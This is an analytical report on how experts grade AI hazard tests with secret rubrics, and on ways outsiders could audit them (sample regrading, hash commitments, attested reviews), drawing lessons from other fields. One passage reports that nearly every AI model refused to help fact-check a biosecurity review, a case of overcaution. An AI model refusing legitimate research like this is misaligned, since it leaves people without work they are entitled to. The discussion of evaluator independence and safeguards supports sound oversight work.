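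Anthropic was exposed to this criticism partly because it had disclosed more than its competitors. It reported ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not said whether they ran any. This creates a bad incentive, because a developer that publishes nothing about its grading gives critics nothing specific to attack.

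Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. In September 2026, outside reviewers agreed that this was probably right, but they thought the decision depended far too heavily on subjective and time-consuming judgements by a few people. They also warned that such judgements may become impractical as models improve and the time for testing shrinks.

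The reviewers could only say that the human-run tests might have involved fewer than ten experts, with three rating the model's help with chemical weapons. It is odd that outsiders have to estimate how many people contributed to such an important decision.

The reviewers could be much more precise about an automated test in which both people and the model design RNA sequences, because Anthropic had published each side's budget. The people were told to spend no more than two to three hours, and the model had one million tokens (the units of text that models process), worth $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability. If anything, this estimate looks cautious, because at the wages the reviewers assume, $150 to $250 an hour, a person's time would cost 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. The objection may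 or may not be right, but nobody could have raised it without the published budgets, and Anthropic can answer it by rerunning the test with a larger token budget.

What worried the reviewers most was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological conclusions, although it had given outside testers a version of the model for other risks, such as autonomous behaviour. Hazardous content is not a convincing explanation. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped to develop two of Anthropic's virology tests, so there are outside organisations that already handle such material. (They would be a poor choice to review the tests they worked on themselves.)

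Reviewers with access do sometimes object. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw non-public material when it assessed Anthropic's February 2026 case that the risk from automated research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review concerned a different risk, but it suggests that outside review need not be a formality.

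Grading matters more when a decision is close. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 was below the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

The other recent critics are gentler. Batalis says explicitly that her questions are not an attack on evaluations. A test can be well designed and still not support a broader claim about real-world danger. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) introduces a review of how far the field's test scores are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner worked at Signature Science for many years and has high praise for the people who do this work.

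Safeguards against misuse can make it harder for outsiders to check even published evidence. Turner tried to have AI agents check the review's facts against its sources, but nearly every model refused because the subject was biosecurity, and Turner had to finish the job by hand.

*Five Things (June 5, 2026)* summarizes an argument that missing a real danger does far more harm than raising a false alarm, so waiting for near-certain evidence carries a risk that critics rarely consider. This is a good reason to act on imperfect tests, but not to withhold how imperfect they are, since a developer can add safeguards and publish its graders' disagreements at the same time.

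### What developers have reason to withhold

Developers rarely explain why they leave out a particular fact about their graders. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted document about protections against chemical, biological and other weapons, comes closest, but its explanation is general. The full internal version contains more detail on proprietary information, information that could help threat actors, and preliminary analyses that Anthropic was still refining. These are all sensible reasons to withhold something, but it is unclear whether any of them covers the number of graders, an agreement statistic or a table of scores.

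The risk of helping threat actors does not justify keeping every detail of grading secret. McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity experts, outside testers and people familiar with testing at major AI companies, and changed or removed criteria in their standard that these people flagged as potentially sensitive. The criteria on the number of graders, blinding and agreement remain. Developers may omit information about the graders themselves only if it is likely to identify individuals. For other information that is truly sensitive, developers can still get credit through an attestation.

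Jin and colleagues have also shown that such figures can be published for hazardous material without helping anyone make a weapon. They report the highest marks the strict expert gave on each part of the harm scale, and mention restoring and re-scoring seven transcripts that had been cut short.

A table of scores needs more care, because results for each named line of the rubric would show which dangerous steps a model gets right, and a malicious reader could use that to decide where to rely on it. Total scores for responses labelled A, B and C would not reveal this. A very high score for one plan could still draw attention to a model, but so does a high average, and developers publish averages. If a result is alarming enough, a developer might reasonably withhold it until safeguards are in place, but that would be a reason to delay the average as well as the table.

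Graders' privacy is a better objection. In a field with very few cleared chemists, colleagues may be able to guess who gave a model a 0, and experts who expect to be recognised may grade less frankly. A developer can reduce this risk by giving graders new labels in each report, but then outsiders cannot see whether a particular grader has become stricter over the years.

Commercial confidentiality could apply if a contractor supplied the graders, since a contractor with an inconsistent panel would not want its competitors to know. But readers most need the agreement statistic when the panel is inconsistent. In a preliminary analysis, a statistic based on five plans is imprecise, and a developer might worry that people will quote it without its interval. STREAM already allows a developer with too little data for a useful statistic to say so and describe the disagreements in words.

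That leaves the effort involved. Developers write model reports under time pressure, often with contributions from several teams and outside testers. McCaslin and colleagues drafted sample answers themselves and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. An invented example for a trial with 12 protocols might read:

> Three virologists from two organisations graded every protocol without knowing which participants had used the model. We took the median of their scores. The absolute-agreement ICC for a single grader was 0.71 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.89). The graders' averages were 54, 51 and 43 points.

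A reader would learn that the graders ranked the protocols fairly consistently, that one grader was much stricter than the others, and that the scores would be too close to a threshold of 50 to tell whether it had been met.

| Information | Best reason to withhold it | Does the reason hold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of graders, blinding, rule for combining scores | The time it takes to write down | No |
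| Agreement statistic | It may be imprecise | No, an interval shows how imprecise |
| Total scores by grader and response | Colleagues might recognise a grader | Partly, but new labels reduce the risk |
| Scores for each named line of the rubric | They show which dangerous steps a model gets right | Yes |
| The responses and the rubric | They contain the dangerous details | Yes |

Embarrassment doesn't seem to fully explain the gaps either, at least at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in a risk report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. A company willing to disclose that could also disclose how many people graded a set of plans. Perhaps nobody realized readers would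 want to know, or nobody required it.

Current proposals would not necessarily change that. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers publish a summary of their test results, a model report for each major release and a risk report at least every six months. A summary can easily leave out the graders. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED), is more useful here because it calls on evaluators to report uncertainty and potential sources of error. Differences between expert graders are an obvious source of error, and any regulator that adopts such a rule could name them explicitly.

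## How have other fields reviewed material they could not publish?

Only a cleared reviewer can regrade the responses to a secret test. Other fields have used cleared reviewers for decades to check examination papers, nuclear warheads, dangerous virus research and tax records.

### Secure examinations

Detroit Edison, an electricity company in Michigan, used secret aptitude tests to choose who would look after its power plant instruments. In 1971 ten workers at one plant applied for six openings. None passed, and the company gave the jobs to other applicants. The workers' union considered the testing unfair and asked for the tests, the answer sheets and the scores.

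The company gave the union a good deal of information, including its studies of how well the tests predicted job performance, an outside consultant's report, sample questions, details of the scoring and every raw score with the names removed. It refused to release the real questions because the tests only worked if applicants couldn't prepare for them. It later offered to show the tests and answer sheets to an industrial psychologist chosen by the union. The union declined, saying it should not have to employ an outsider for normal union work.

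The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that handles such disputes, ordered the company to give everything directly to the union, which would have to keep the tests secret and return them afterwards. In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this part of the order by five votes to four. The majority doubted that a court could punish the union for breaking the secrecy rules, because the union had not been a party to the appeals court case that enforced them. Justice White dissented, arguing that the union had dealt with the company for decades and had every reason to keep its word. He also thought the cost of a psychologist might discourage the union from asking for the material. The case then returned to the appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, which refused to enforce direct delivery of the tests.

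Both sides had a point. A psychologist's promise of secrecy is more credible because breaking it could damage their professional reputation. But a right to inspect a test is of little use to a critic who can't afford to hire an inspector.

The arbitrator in the original dispute never saw the questions, but found evidence in the company's own statistics that the pass mark was too high, because it excluded some people who would probably have done the job well. Three of the ten applicants had scored between 9.3 and 10.3. The arbitrator told the company to let them show other qualifications, and one of them got a promotion. However, an administrative law judge pointed out that without the tests the union could not look for biased questions or check that the company had marked the answers correctly.

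The company's psychologists considered themselves bound by their profession's rules. The 1974 edition of what is now called the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* prohibited them from disclosing aptitude tests or scores to unauthorised people. But the Standards also described how to show that a test predicts performance, and federal guidelines on hiring tests referred employers to those methods. The current edition, from 2014, calls for evidence of consistency between graders whenever scoring involves subjective judgement. A testing programme can supply all this evidence without releasing any test questions.

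New York instead chose disclosure for admission tests to colleges and professional schools. In 1979, after lobbying by consumer and civil-rights groups, the state adopted what Education Week (1990) called the only law of its kind in the country. New York State's *Disclosure of Test Contents* (2023) gives testing companies 30 days after releasing the results to file every question that counted towards the score, the accepted answers and the rules for converting raw points into reported scores. Companies must also submit their studies of validity and fairness. Questions that don't count towards the score are exempt, so companies can keep reusing secret questions to link one year's test to the next.

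Testing organisations challenged New York's test disclosure law in court. Early in 1990 a federal court ruled that the law's disclosure provisions conflicted with copyright law. Walsh (1990) reported in *Test-Makers File Challenge to N.Y. Disclosure Law* that the College Board and others then sued for permission to offer some examinations without disclosing them. The law stayed in force with more exceptions. Under the amended text that the New York State Senate publishes, companies designate in advance which test dates require prompt disclosure, and have up to three years to file the other tests. For some tests, New York State's *Disclosure of Test Contents* (2019) requires a filing only every three, five or eight years. The tests that the fewest people take have the longest interval, presumably because more frequent disclosure would use up a small programme's questions too quickly.

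The owner of a secret test can also hire an auditor. The Buros Center for Testing at the University of Nebraska develops no tests itself. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it reviews commercial tests that publishers submit, while the owners of proprietary tests and state testing programmes can request an audit. Its *Evaluation and Oversight* lists services including observing human graders at work and independently repeating critical calculations.

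One Buros audit concerned a reading test in Florida. The share of third-grade pupils rated proficient rose from 67% in 2005 to 75% in 2006, then fell to 69% in 2007, and the state's education department asked Buros to investigate. Geisinger, Foley and colleagues (2007), in *Report on the 2006 and 2007 Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test*, concluded that the most likely cause was the placement of the anchor questions, which were unreleased questions repeated from earlier years. These questions came an average of 19.4 places earlier in the test than before in 2006, compared with 4.6 places in 2007. Pupils tend to do better on a question when it comes earlier. The scaling procedure counted this improvement as better reading ability and raised everyone's scores.

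The published report includes a chart of how far each anchor question moved and how much easier it became, but leaves out the questions' wording. It is a good example of how much an auditor can explain about a secret test. The audit's independence is weaker, because the department under review had commissioned it and had already noticed the moved questions. Geisinger and colleagues also write, oddly for auditors, that their report "should end the discussion of this issue".

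Buros later audited how Florida graded essays. In June 2012 the Florida Department of Education (2012) announced that the programme met "best-practice standards", and mentioned further down in the announcement that Buros had recommended additional measures of inter-rater reliability. The department put the full 63-page report on its website, so readers did not have to rely on the department's summary.

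### Nuclear weapons laboratories

The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, so the scientists who maintain its warheads can no longer detonate one to check that it works. They rely partly on expert review, much as testers of hazardous AI answers do. Two government laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, are responsible for the nuclear parts of the warheads, and a third, Sandia, is responsible for most of the rest. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) estimates that each laboratory takes part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year, about half of which involve nobody from outside the laboratory.

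Since 2008 Los Alamos and Livermore have also assessed each other's warheads every year. The director of one laboratory specifies the issues, and a team at the other examines them with its own software and physical models, then reports directly to that director. The director considers the team's findings and the response from the director's own designers, then writes an annual letter on the state of the warheads. Current and former directors told the committee that the process works because it has no winner or loser and no funding depends on the result. The law also requires a red team, with members from all three laboratories, to challenge the assumptions behind each annual assessment.

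The teams' different methods matter as much as their different employers. Both laboratories trust a result more when two teams start from different assumptions and get similar answers. If the answers differ, the laboratories look for the reason, and this has settled some long-standing disagreements about how plutonium behaves. The committee mentions a concern that the laboratories are becoming too alike as staff move between them and share software, and panels of graders from one contractor run the same risk.

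Outside reviewers sometimes notice errors that insiders miss. Sandia's in-house reviewers missed a mathematical error in a system that keeps a warhead safe. A reviewer from Britain's weapons laboratory, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it, and the US Air Force made changes. Because the laboratories chose such examples for the committee, the examples show that outside review can help but not how often it does.

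Thorough reviews have been hard to sustain. In 1996 and 1997, two teams independently reassessed every component of one warhead. The laboratories then replaced these reassessments with smaller reviews, which people considered less cumbersome. In a later design competition, each team criticised the other's warhead at a large meeting in front of defence officials. Both designs improved, but the laboratories came away resentful and mistrustful of the agency in charge. The committee recommended letting the scientists answer technical criticism before anyone presents the results to outsiders.

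The National Academies describe the laboratories' peer review as "healthy and robust" overall, but criticise Los Alamos and Livermore for having little written guidance on when to hold a review, who should take part and what to do with the findings. They also criticise Sandia for using too few outside experts. The public can read these general conclusions but not the reviews behind them, so it has to trust the committee's judgement. The US Department of Energy, which oversees the laboratories, paid for the study, but the committee was still willing to criticise how the department's nuclear agency had run the design competition.

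### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That year, two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* reporting that they had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should publish them. The board could give advice but had no legal power over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

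Members read both papers in full and spent hundreds of hours on them in closed discussions. In December 2011 they recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

The recommendation assumed that someone would pass the missing details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns explains that no good international mechanism existed for this and that no agency was willing to take it on. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting called for full publication. The researchers presented additional data there and then revised their papers. The US government reconvened the board at the end of March.

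This time the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. According to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, officials had effectively ruled out redaction by then, so members had to choose between full publication and none.

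The reversal is hard to interpret because the papers, the evidence and the options had all changed. Members may also have changed their minds about how much danger was acceptable. The board could have tested this by voting again on the original versions, much as graders can re-score anchor responses, but its task was to judge only the revised ones.

The divided vote, on Fouchier's paper, is more informative. All 18 voting members could read the same papers, hear the same briefings and question the authors. Yet two members picked at random would have voted the same way only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected if everyone had voted at random. A majority of a randomly picked three-member panel would have opposed publication about one time in four. Hazard tests often rely on panels of about that size, and even when three experts agree, readers rarely know whether a larger panel would have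 agreed too.

NSABB members disagreed about facts as well as values. In the board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term. The minority called the data in Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted that publication would soon help health officials, who were poorly equipped to detect such a virus in time. The board printed both sets of reasons together with the vote. This was probably the best part of the episode, because readers could see how divided the experts were, and why, without learning how to repeat the experiments.

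The rest of the process was harder to judge from outside. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reports the main complaints in a leaked letter by Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. Osterholm thought that officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had designed the meeting's agenda to produce the outcome, that the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, and that the classified security briefing was close to useless.

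The NIH denied this. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), the NIH official Amy Patterson replied that Osterholm had received the draft agenda and sent no comments, that the board's members were impartial experts, and that many had found the briefing thorough. Osterholm's research centre publishes CIDRAP News, though the outlet reported both sides. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the meeting was closed and the briefing was classified.

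One of the NIH's institutes had funded the research, and that institute's director sat on the board as a non-voting member. Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, proposes replacing the board with an independent commission that has its own staff and budget and can set its own agenda. The agency that funded a piece of research would have only a limited part in discussing it. Ehrlich, a retired judge, was on the board and in the minority, but the NIH had a conflict of interest whichever side was right. A year later, US policy moved partly in this direction. Officials above the funding agency had to approve certain flu experiments before the agency could fund them.

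Ehrlich also describes how secrecy damaged the board's credibility, even when its critics had the facts wrong. Members had sworn confidentiality, so they could not correct inaccurate leaks and press reports.

### Confidential data in economics

Economists often work with tax, health or employment records that only accredited researchers may use. Other researchers can read the results but can't rerun the analysis. *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a trusted third party rerun it for them. Pérignon and a colleague founded cascad, a nonprofit certification agency in France, to do this.

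Cascad works with CASD, a French data centre that lets accredited researchers analyse confidential records in a secure computing environment. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* describes the procedure:

1. The researcher sends cascad the paper, the computer code and a description of the data and software.
2. CASD sets up a virtual computer that contains the code and the confidential data.
3. A cascad reviewer, accredited by France's committee on statistical confidentiality, runs the code and compares the results with the paper's tables and figures.
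4. If the results match, the researcher receives a certificate. The reviewer's access ends with the check, which should take no more than four weeks.

Cascad charges €500 for each certificate. CASD pays for its own part of the first check on a project, then charges €2,000 for each further check. By 2024, 91 journals had published 134 articles based on CASD data. Without cascad as a shared reviewer, each journal would have had to go through a long accreditation process to check its own articles.

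These checks are useful because economists' code often fails to reproduce the published results. Pérignon's *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility* gives the example of a project in which 168 research teams analysed the same financial data. When cascad reran the teams' code on that data, it got exactly the same results only 52% of the time. Such failures can happen without bad faith, since missing files and programming errors are common.

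Cascad certifies only that a result is reproducible. In *Reproducibility and Transparency versus Privacy and Confidentiality* (2023), Vilhuber, the data editor of the American Economic Association, calls a result reproducible if the same data and code give it again, and replicable if a new study of the same question reaches a consistent result. An economist who consistently uses a badly chosen method can therefore still get a certificate. For a hazard test, recalculating an agreement statistic from the stored scores would check reproducibility, while having new experts grade the responses would be closer to replication.

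The public also learns little about the check itself. Cascad's reviewers write a detailed report of every step, problem and discrepancy. For a journal article, the report goes to the journal's data editor, who decides whether the paper has passed. TRACE's *Transparency Certified*, a presentation about certifying research, calls this a "transparency gap", because readers who see only a certificate don't know what the reviewer did. If a researcher voluntarily asks for a check and fails it, CASD's procedure doesn't call for a public announcement.

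### Independence, access and public dissent

| Case | Who chose the reviewers | What reviewers could see | What the public could see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detroit Edison's offer | The union | Tests and answer sheets | Nothing, because the union declined |
| Buros in Florida | The department under review | Data on unreleased questions | A full report without the questions |
| Weapons laboratories | Mostly the laboratories | Designs, data and models | Occasional general studies |
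| H5N1 board | The government, which had funded the research | Full papers and a classified briefing | The votes, with both sides' reasons |
| Cascad | The researcher or the journal | Data and code | A certificate |

Detroit Edison's offer gave reviewers the most independence from the organisation under review, because it let the critic choose the expert. In the other cases, the party under review or its sponsor usually had some say in who the reviewers were. Such reviews can still be valuable, as the weapons laboratories show, but it is more important that their reviewers can disagree in public. Only the H5N1 board published a formal dissent. Its members had read the full papers, so reviewers can see dangerous material in depth and still discuss their conclusions publicly.

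Each case differs from a hazard test in ways that limit what developers can copy. The Detroit arbitrator could correct the pass mark because the company had compared test scores with supervisors' ratings of people already in the job. Hazard testers have no comparable record of which weapons plans succeeded. Exam owners can also write new questions after a leak, and New York's delayed disclosure works because old questions harm nobody. A hazardous rubric would still be dangerous after a leak or a delay.

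The weapons laboratories have two full teams of experts, decades of results from real explosions and one government owner. AI developers collectively have few experts with security clearances, and they compete for customers. A reviewer from a rival company could gain from giving a harsh verdict or from seeing how the developer runs its tests. The developer also has more to lose from a review than a laboratory director has from the yearly exchange, since a bad result can delay a product.

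The H5N1 board is the closest comparison to a hazard panel because it had to judge how much a text would help someone cause harm. But it was deciding whether to publish two papers, whereas a hazard panel scores successive models against a threshold that must stay the same from year to year. The board's reversal gives little reason to expect expert discussion alone to produce that consistency.

The economists' method works well for checking the statistics but badly for checking the grading. If cascad runs the same code on the same data and gets a different number, something has gone wrong, but two experts may both grade a protocol properly and still give it different scores. With the variances from the yeast example, their scores would have to differ by about 28 points out of 100 before the gap stood out from ordinary disagreement.

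## Which arrangements would let outsiders check a secret rubric?

To check a score from a secret rubric, outsiders need some idea of what scores other graders would have given and whether the rubric rewards the right things. The easiest arrangements only require the developer to publish a little more. Others let someone else read the secret material, or use cryptography to reduce how much anyone has to take on trust.

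### Publishing more without publishing the rubric

To redact a rubric, an expert keeps the harmless lines and replaces each of the others with a label such as "laboratory technique, 1 point, critical failure". If the yeast rubric were dangerous, the developer might print step 9 (the bottle without sugar) and hide the water temperature in step 3. Readers could see how the rubric distributes its points and whether the visible lines are clear enough for two people to apply the same way. They could not tell whether the hidden lines are right, or whether the developer printed only its best ones. McCaslin and colleagues accept redacted grading instructions, but developers rarely publish them.

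Redacting the rubric might take an expert a day, mostly spent deciding what is safe to publish. A capable model may be able to fill in a short gap from the words around it, so replacing a whole line is safer than blacking out a number. The developer can also test the redaction before publishing by asking its strongest model to reconstruct the missing text.

An anonymous table of total scores takes almost no extra work to publish, because the developer already has the numbers, but readers have to trust that it is complete. A developer that graded 60 responses and published only the 50 on which its graders agreed best would make its grading look more reliable than it was. Announcing the number of responses before grading starts makes this kind of selection harder. Anthropic's chart of individual red-team ratings is a partial example of such a table.

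Outsiders could learn more about the graders from a harmless twin rubric. The developer writes a second rubric for a safe task, with about as many steps and critical failures as the secret one and a similar mix of clear and vague lines. The same experts grade responses to both tasks. The developer then publishes everything about the safe task, including the responses and each grader's scores, so that any qualified person can regrade the responses.

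This would help a panel of three find out how strict it is compared with other experts, which it cannot do alone. Suppose 50 outside biologists and the three vetted experts all grade the same 40 harmless protocols. Assuming the yeast variances, comparing their scores would estimate the panel's severity with a standard error of about 1.1 points. If severity on the harmless task had a correlation of 0.7 with severity on the hazardous one, adjusting for the measured severity would cut the severity error in the secret scores from 3.2 points to about 2.4.

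Nobody seems to have measured that correlation for vetted experts, and without it a twin is weak evidence. A small panel can give only a rough estimate, since three graders would rank in the same order of strictness on both tasks one time in six by chance. Graders may also take more care when they know the public will see their work. A twin also can't show whether the secret rubric's technical lines are correct.

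The main burden is writing and grading a second test, which probably takes several weeks of expert time. The developer also has to replace this twin test from time to time, because models may learn it once it is published. AISI's petunia task is the closest existing example, but AISI used it to explain an autograder, not to compare how severely a panel grades safe and hazardous material.

### What an attestation is worth

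Under STREAM, a developer can give sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, instead of publishing them. It confirms in the model report that it has done so, and the independent party provides an attestation. McCaslin and colleagues ask only that the attestation be relevant to the withheld information, so either of these invented statements might qualify:

> We received the grading rubric and confirm that it contains 100 points.

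> Two of our virologists read the rubric and all 40 protocols. They graded 20 of them without seeing the earlier scores, and their average score was four points lower. They would change two of the rubric's requirements, but neither change would affect the developer's conclusion. The developer could not edit this statement.

A short statement from outside reviewers proves that a rubric exists. A longer one tells readers who reviewed the rubric, what they did and where they disagreed, but this review would take each virologist a week or more if the protocols were long. In both cases, readers have to trust the reviewers' competence and independence.

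Government institutes are well placed to check a secret rubric because they can hire people with security clearances and compare the rubric with classified knowledge of real threats. But a developer can leave them out if access is voluntary. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that the UK's AISI took no part in testing Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model.

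### What independence involves

The terms of METR's reviews show what an outside reviewer has to negotiate. The reviews described here concern risks other than biological weapons, but a review of a secret rubric would raise the same questions.

In November, METR (2026) published a short assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.2 can do AI research. METR worked under an unpaid agreement, with access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's model report. Readers therefore know that METR accepts every sentence, but not what, if anything, Anthropic removed or softened.

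Giving reviewers the right to disclose redactions largely solves this problem. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still couldn't check the conclusions, but they knew how much they had to take on trust.

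The terms of a review can also be more restrictive than what happens in practice. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback led only to minor changes. The right to veto still matters when nobody uses it, because a reviewer who expects a veto may write more cautiously. It also means that the public may never hear of an unfavourable review.

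Outside evaluators are getting more access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), there are six evaluators, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that a reviewer with extensive access can disagree in public. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

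Who reviews the rubric and who pays them also matter. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Yet Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consultancy, to embed evaluators, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. An evaluator investing that much has a reason to avoid upsetting its client.

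Developers have also tried to limit what evaluators can publish. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), two people familiar with the negotiations said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This could harm hazard testing, because having the same biologists grade several companies' models helps put the scores on a common scale.

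Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks in other ways. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is a broader proposal from the research institute RUSI, which consulted 39 experts for it.

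In biology, SecureBio already works fairly independently. When it reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. SecureBio also checked its assessment against AEF-1, which METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes as a standard covering the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. SecureBio reported a weakness in one version's built-in safeguards before release, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version. But SecureBio was applying its own tests, and nobody seems to have published a review in which an outsider read and regraded a developer's secret rubric for a biological test.

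There is also an argument against relying on reviewers' judgement at all. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or refute. The paper concerns the risk of losing control of AI, where there are no settled ways to measure the danger. Grading is easier to audit because the claims can be very specific. For example, a reviewer can test the claim that a second panel's average score for these protocols would be within five points of the original panel's, without deciding whether the model is safe.

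### Grading a random sample again

The most direct test of such a claim is to have a second panel regrade some of the responses. The developer first finalizes the list of responses so that it can't drop awkward ones later. The reviewer then draws a random sample from the list. Vetted experts with no ties to the original graders score the sample with the same rubric, without seeing the earlier scores or knowing who or what wrote each response. For each sampled response, the analyst subtracts the old score from the new one.

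The number of responses depends on how small a shift the reviewer wants to detect. Suppose the paired differences have a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point rubric, close to the 14 points that the yeast variances imply for two graders. To detect a five-point shift, the reviewer needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 5² = 70.6, or 71 responses.

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a shift that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real one. (Using the t-distribution raises the number to 73.) Smaller shifts need many more responses:

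| Shift to detect | Responses needed | Time per grader at two hours each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | 197 | 394 hours |
| 5 points | 71 | 142 hours |
| 10 points | 18 | 36 hours |

The outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 assumed that expert time costs $150 to $250 an hour. At that rate, having three experts each grade all 71 responses would cost about $64,000 to $107,000, a small sum for a leading developer. If both panels average three graders' scores, fewer than 20 responses may be enough, because averaging partly cancels chance errors.

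Uplift trials often have too few responses for a precise check. With the same standard deviation, regrading all 12 protocols from the participants who used Claude Mythos Preview would reliably detect only shifts of about 13 points or more.

A bigger sample also can't show which panel is right. With the yeast variances, the difference in average severity between two panels of three would have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, even if both panels came from the same pool of competent experts. A five-point gap is therefore unremarkable, and only a gap of about nine points would suggest something beyond chance in the choice of graders. If the gap is smaller, a reader should average the two panels, which reduces the severity error from 3.2 to 2.2 points. If the threshold lies between the two panels' averages, the test is inconclusive.

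The reviewer should regrade the highest-scoring responses, since those matter most, but should measure the shift in scores between panels using only the random sample. Responses that scored high partly by luck will tend to score lower the second time, even if both panels are equally strict. With one grader per panel and a reliability of 0.50, a response that scored 20 points above average the first time should score only about 10 points above average the second time.

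In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, three experts check an autograder by regrading a random 192 of 1,920 responses. A sample of that size could be used to detect a shift of about three points, but the example gives only a rank correlation, which would not show it. Examination boards routinely regrade samples, but no developer appears to have published a second panel's regrade of a hazard test graded by people.

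### Publishing a hash before the test

A second panel needs the same rubric that the first panel used, and a cryptographic hash function offers an easy way to show that nobody has changed it. The function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text.

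Before testing begins, the developer adds a long random string, called a salt, to the rubric and publishes a dated hash of the two together. Later, the developer shows the rubric and salt to a cleared reviewer, who recomputes the hash. If the developer had changed the yeast rubric's temperature range from 35–40 °C to 30–45 °C after seeing the results, the two hashes would not match.

The secret salt prevents people from testing guesses about the rubric. If the hash had no salt, someone who knew the whole rubric except for the temperature range could hash versions with every plausible range until one matched.

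A developer can also hash each line separately, with its own salt, and publish the hashes. It could then reveal step 9 and its salt, and anyone could confirm that the line was in the rubric from the start, while the other 19 stay secret. This would make a redacted rubric more credible. The developer could also publish hashes of the responses and the graders' original scores, so that it couldn't edit them without detection before a reviewer arrives.

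Publishing a hash of the rubric and later checking it against the reviewer's copy takes a few minutes. A match proves that the text existed when the hash was published and that the reviewer is seeing the same text. It doesn't prove that the graders used that text, or that they understood it the same way throughout. A developer could also publish hashes of several rubrics and later reveal whichever gave the most convenient result, so the developer should label each hash with the test it belongs to, and the reviewer should ask about any unexplained hashes. If graders find a real mistake in the rubric, the developer can publish a hash of the corrected version and show the reviewer both versions.

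Programmers have used such commitments for decades. Developers have no good reason not to publish one for a hazard rubric, but none seems to have done so.

### Hashing the answers themselves

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, uses hashes for a more ambitious purpose, letting anyone run a hazardous test without seeing the answers. The method has four steps:

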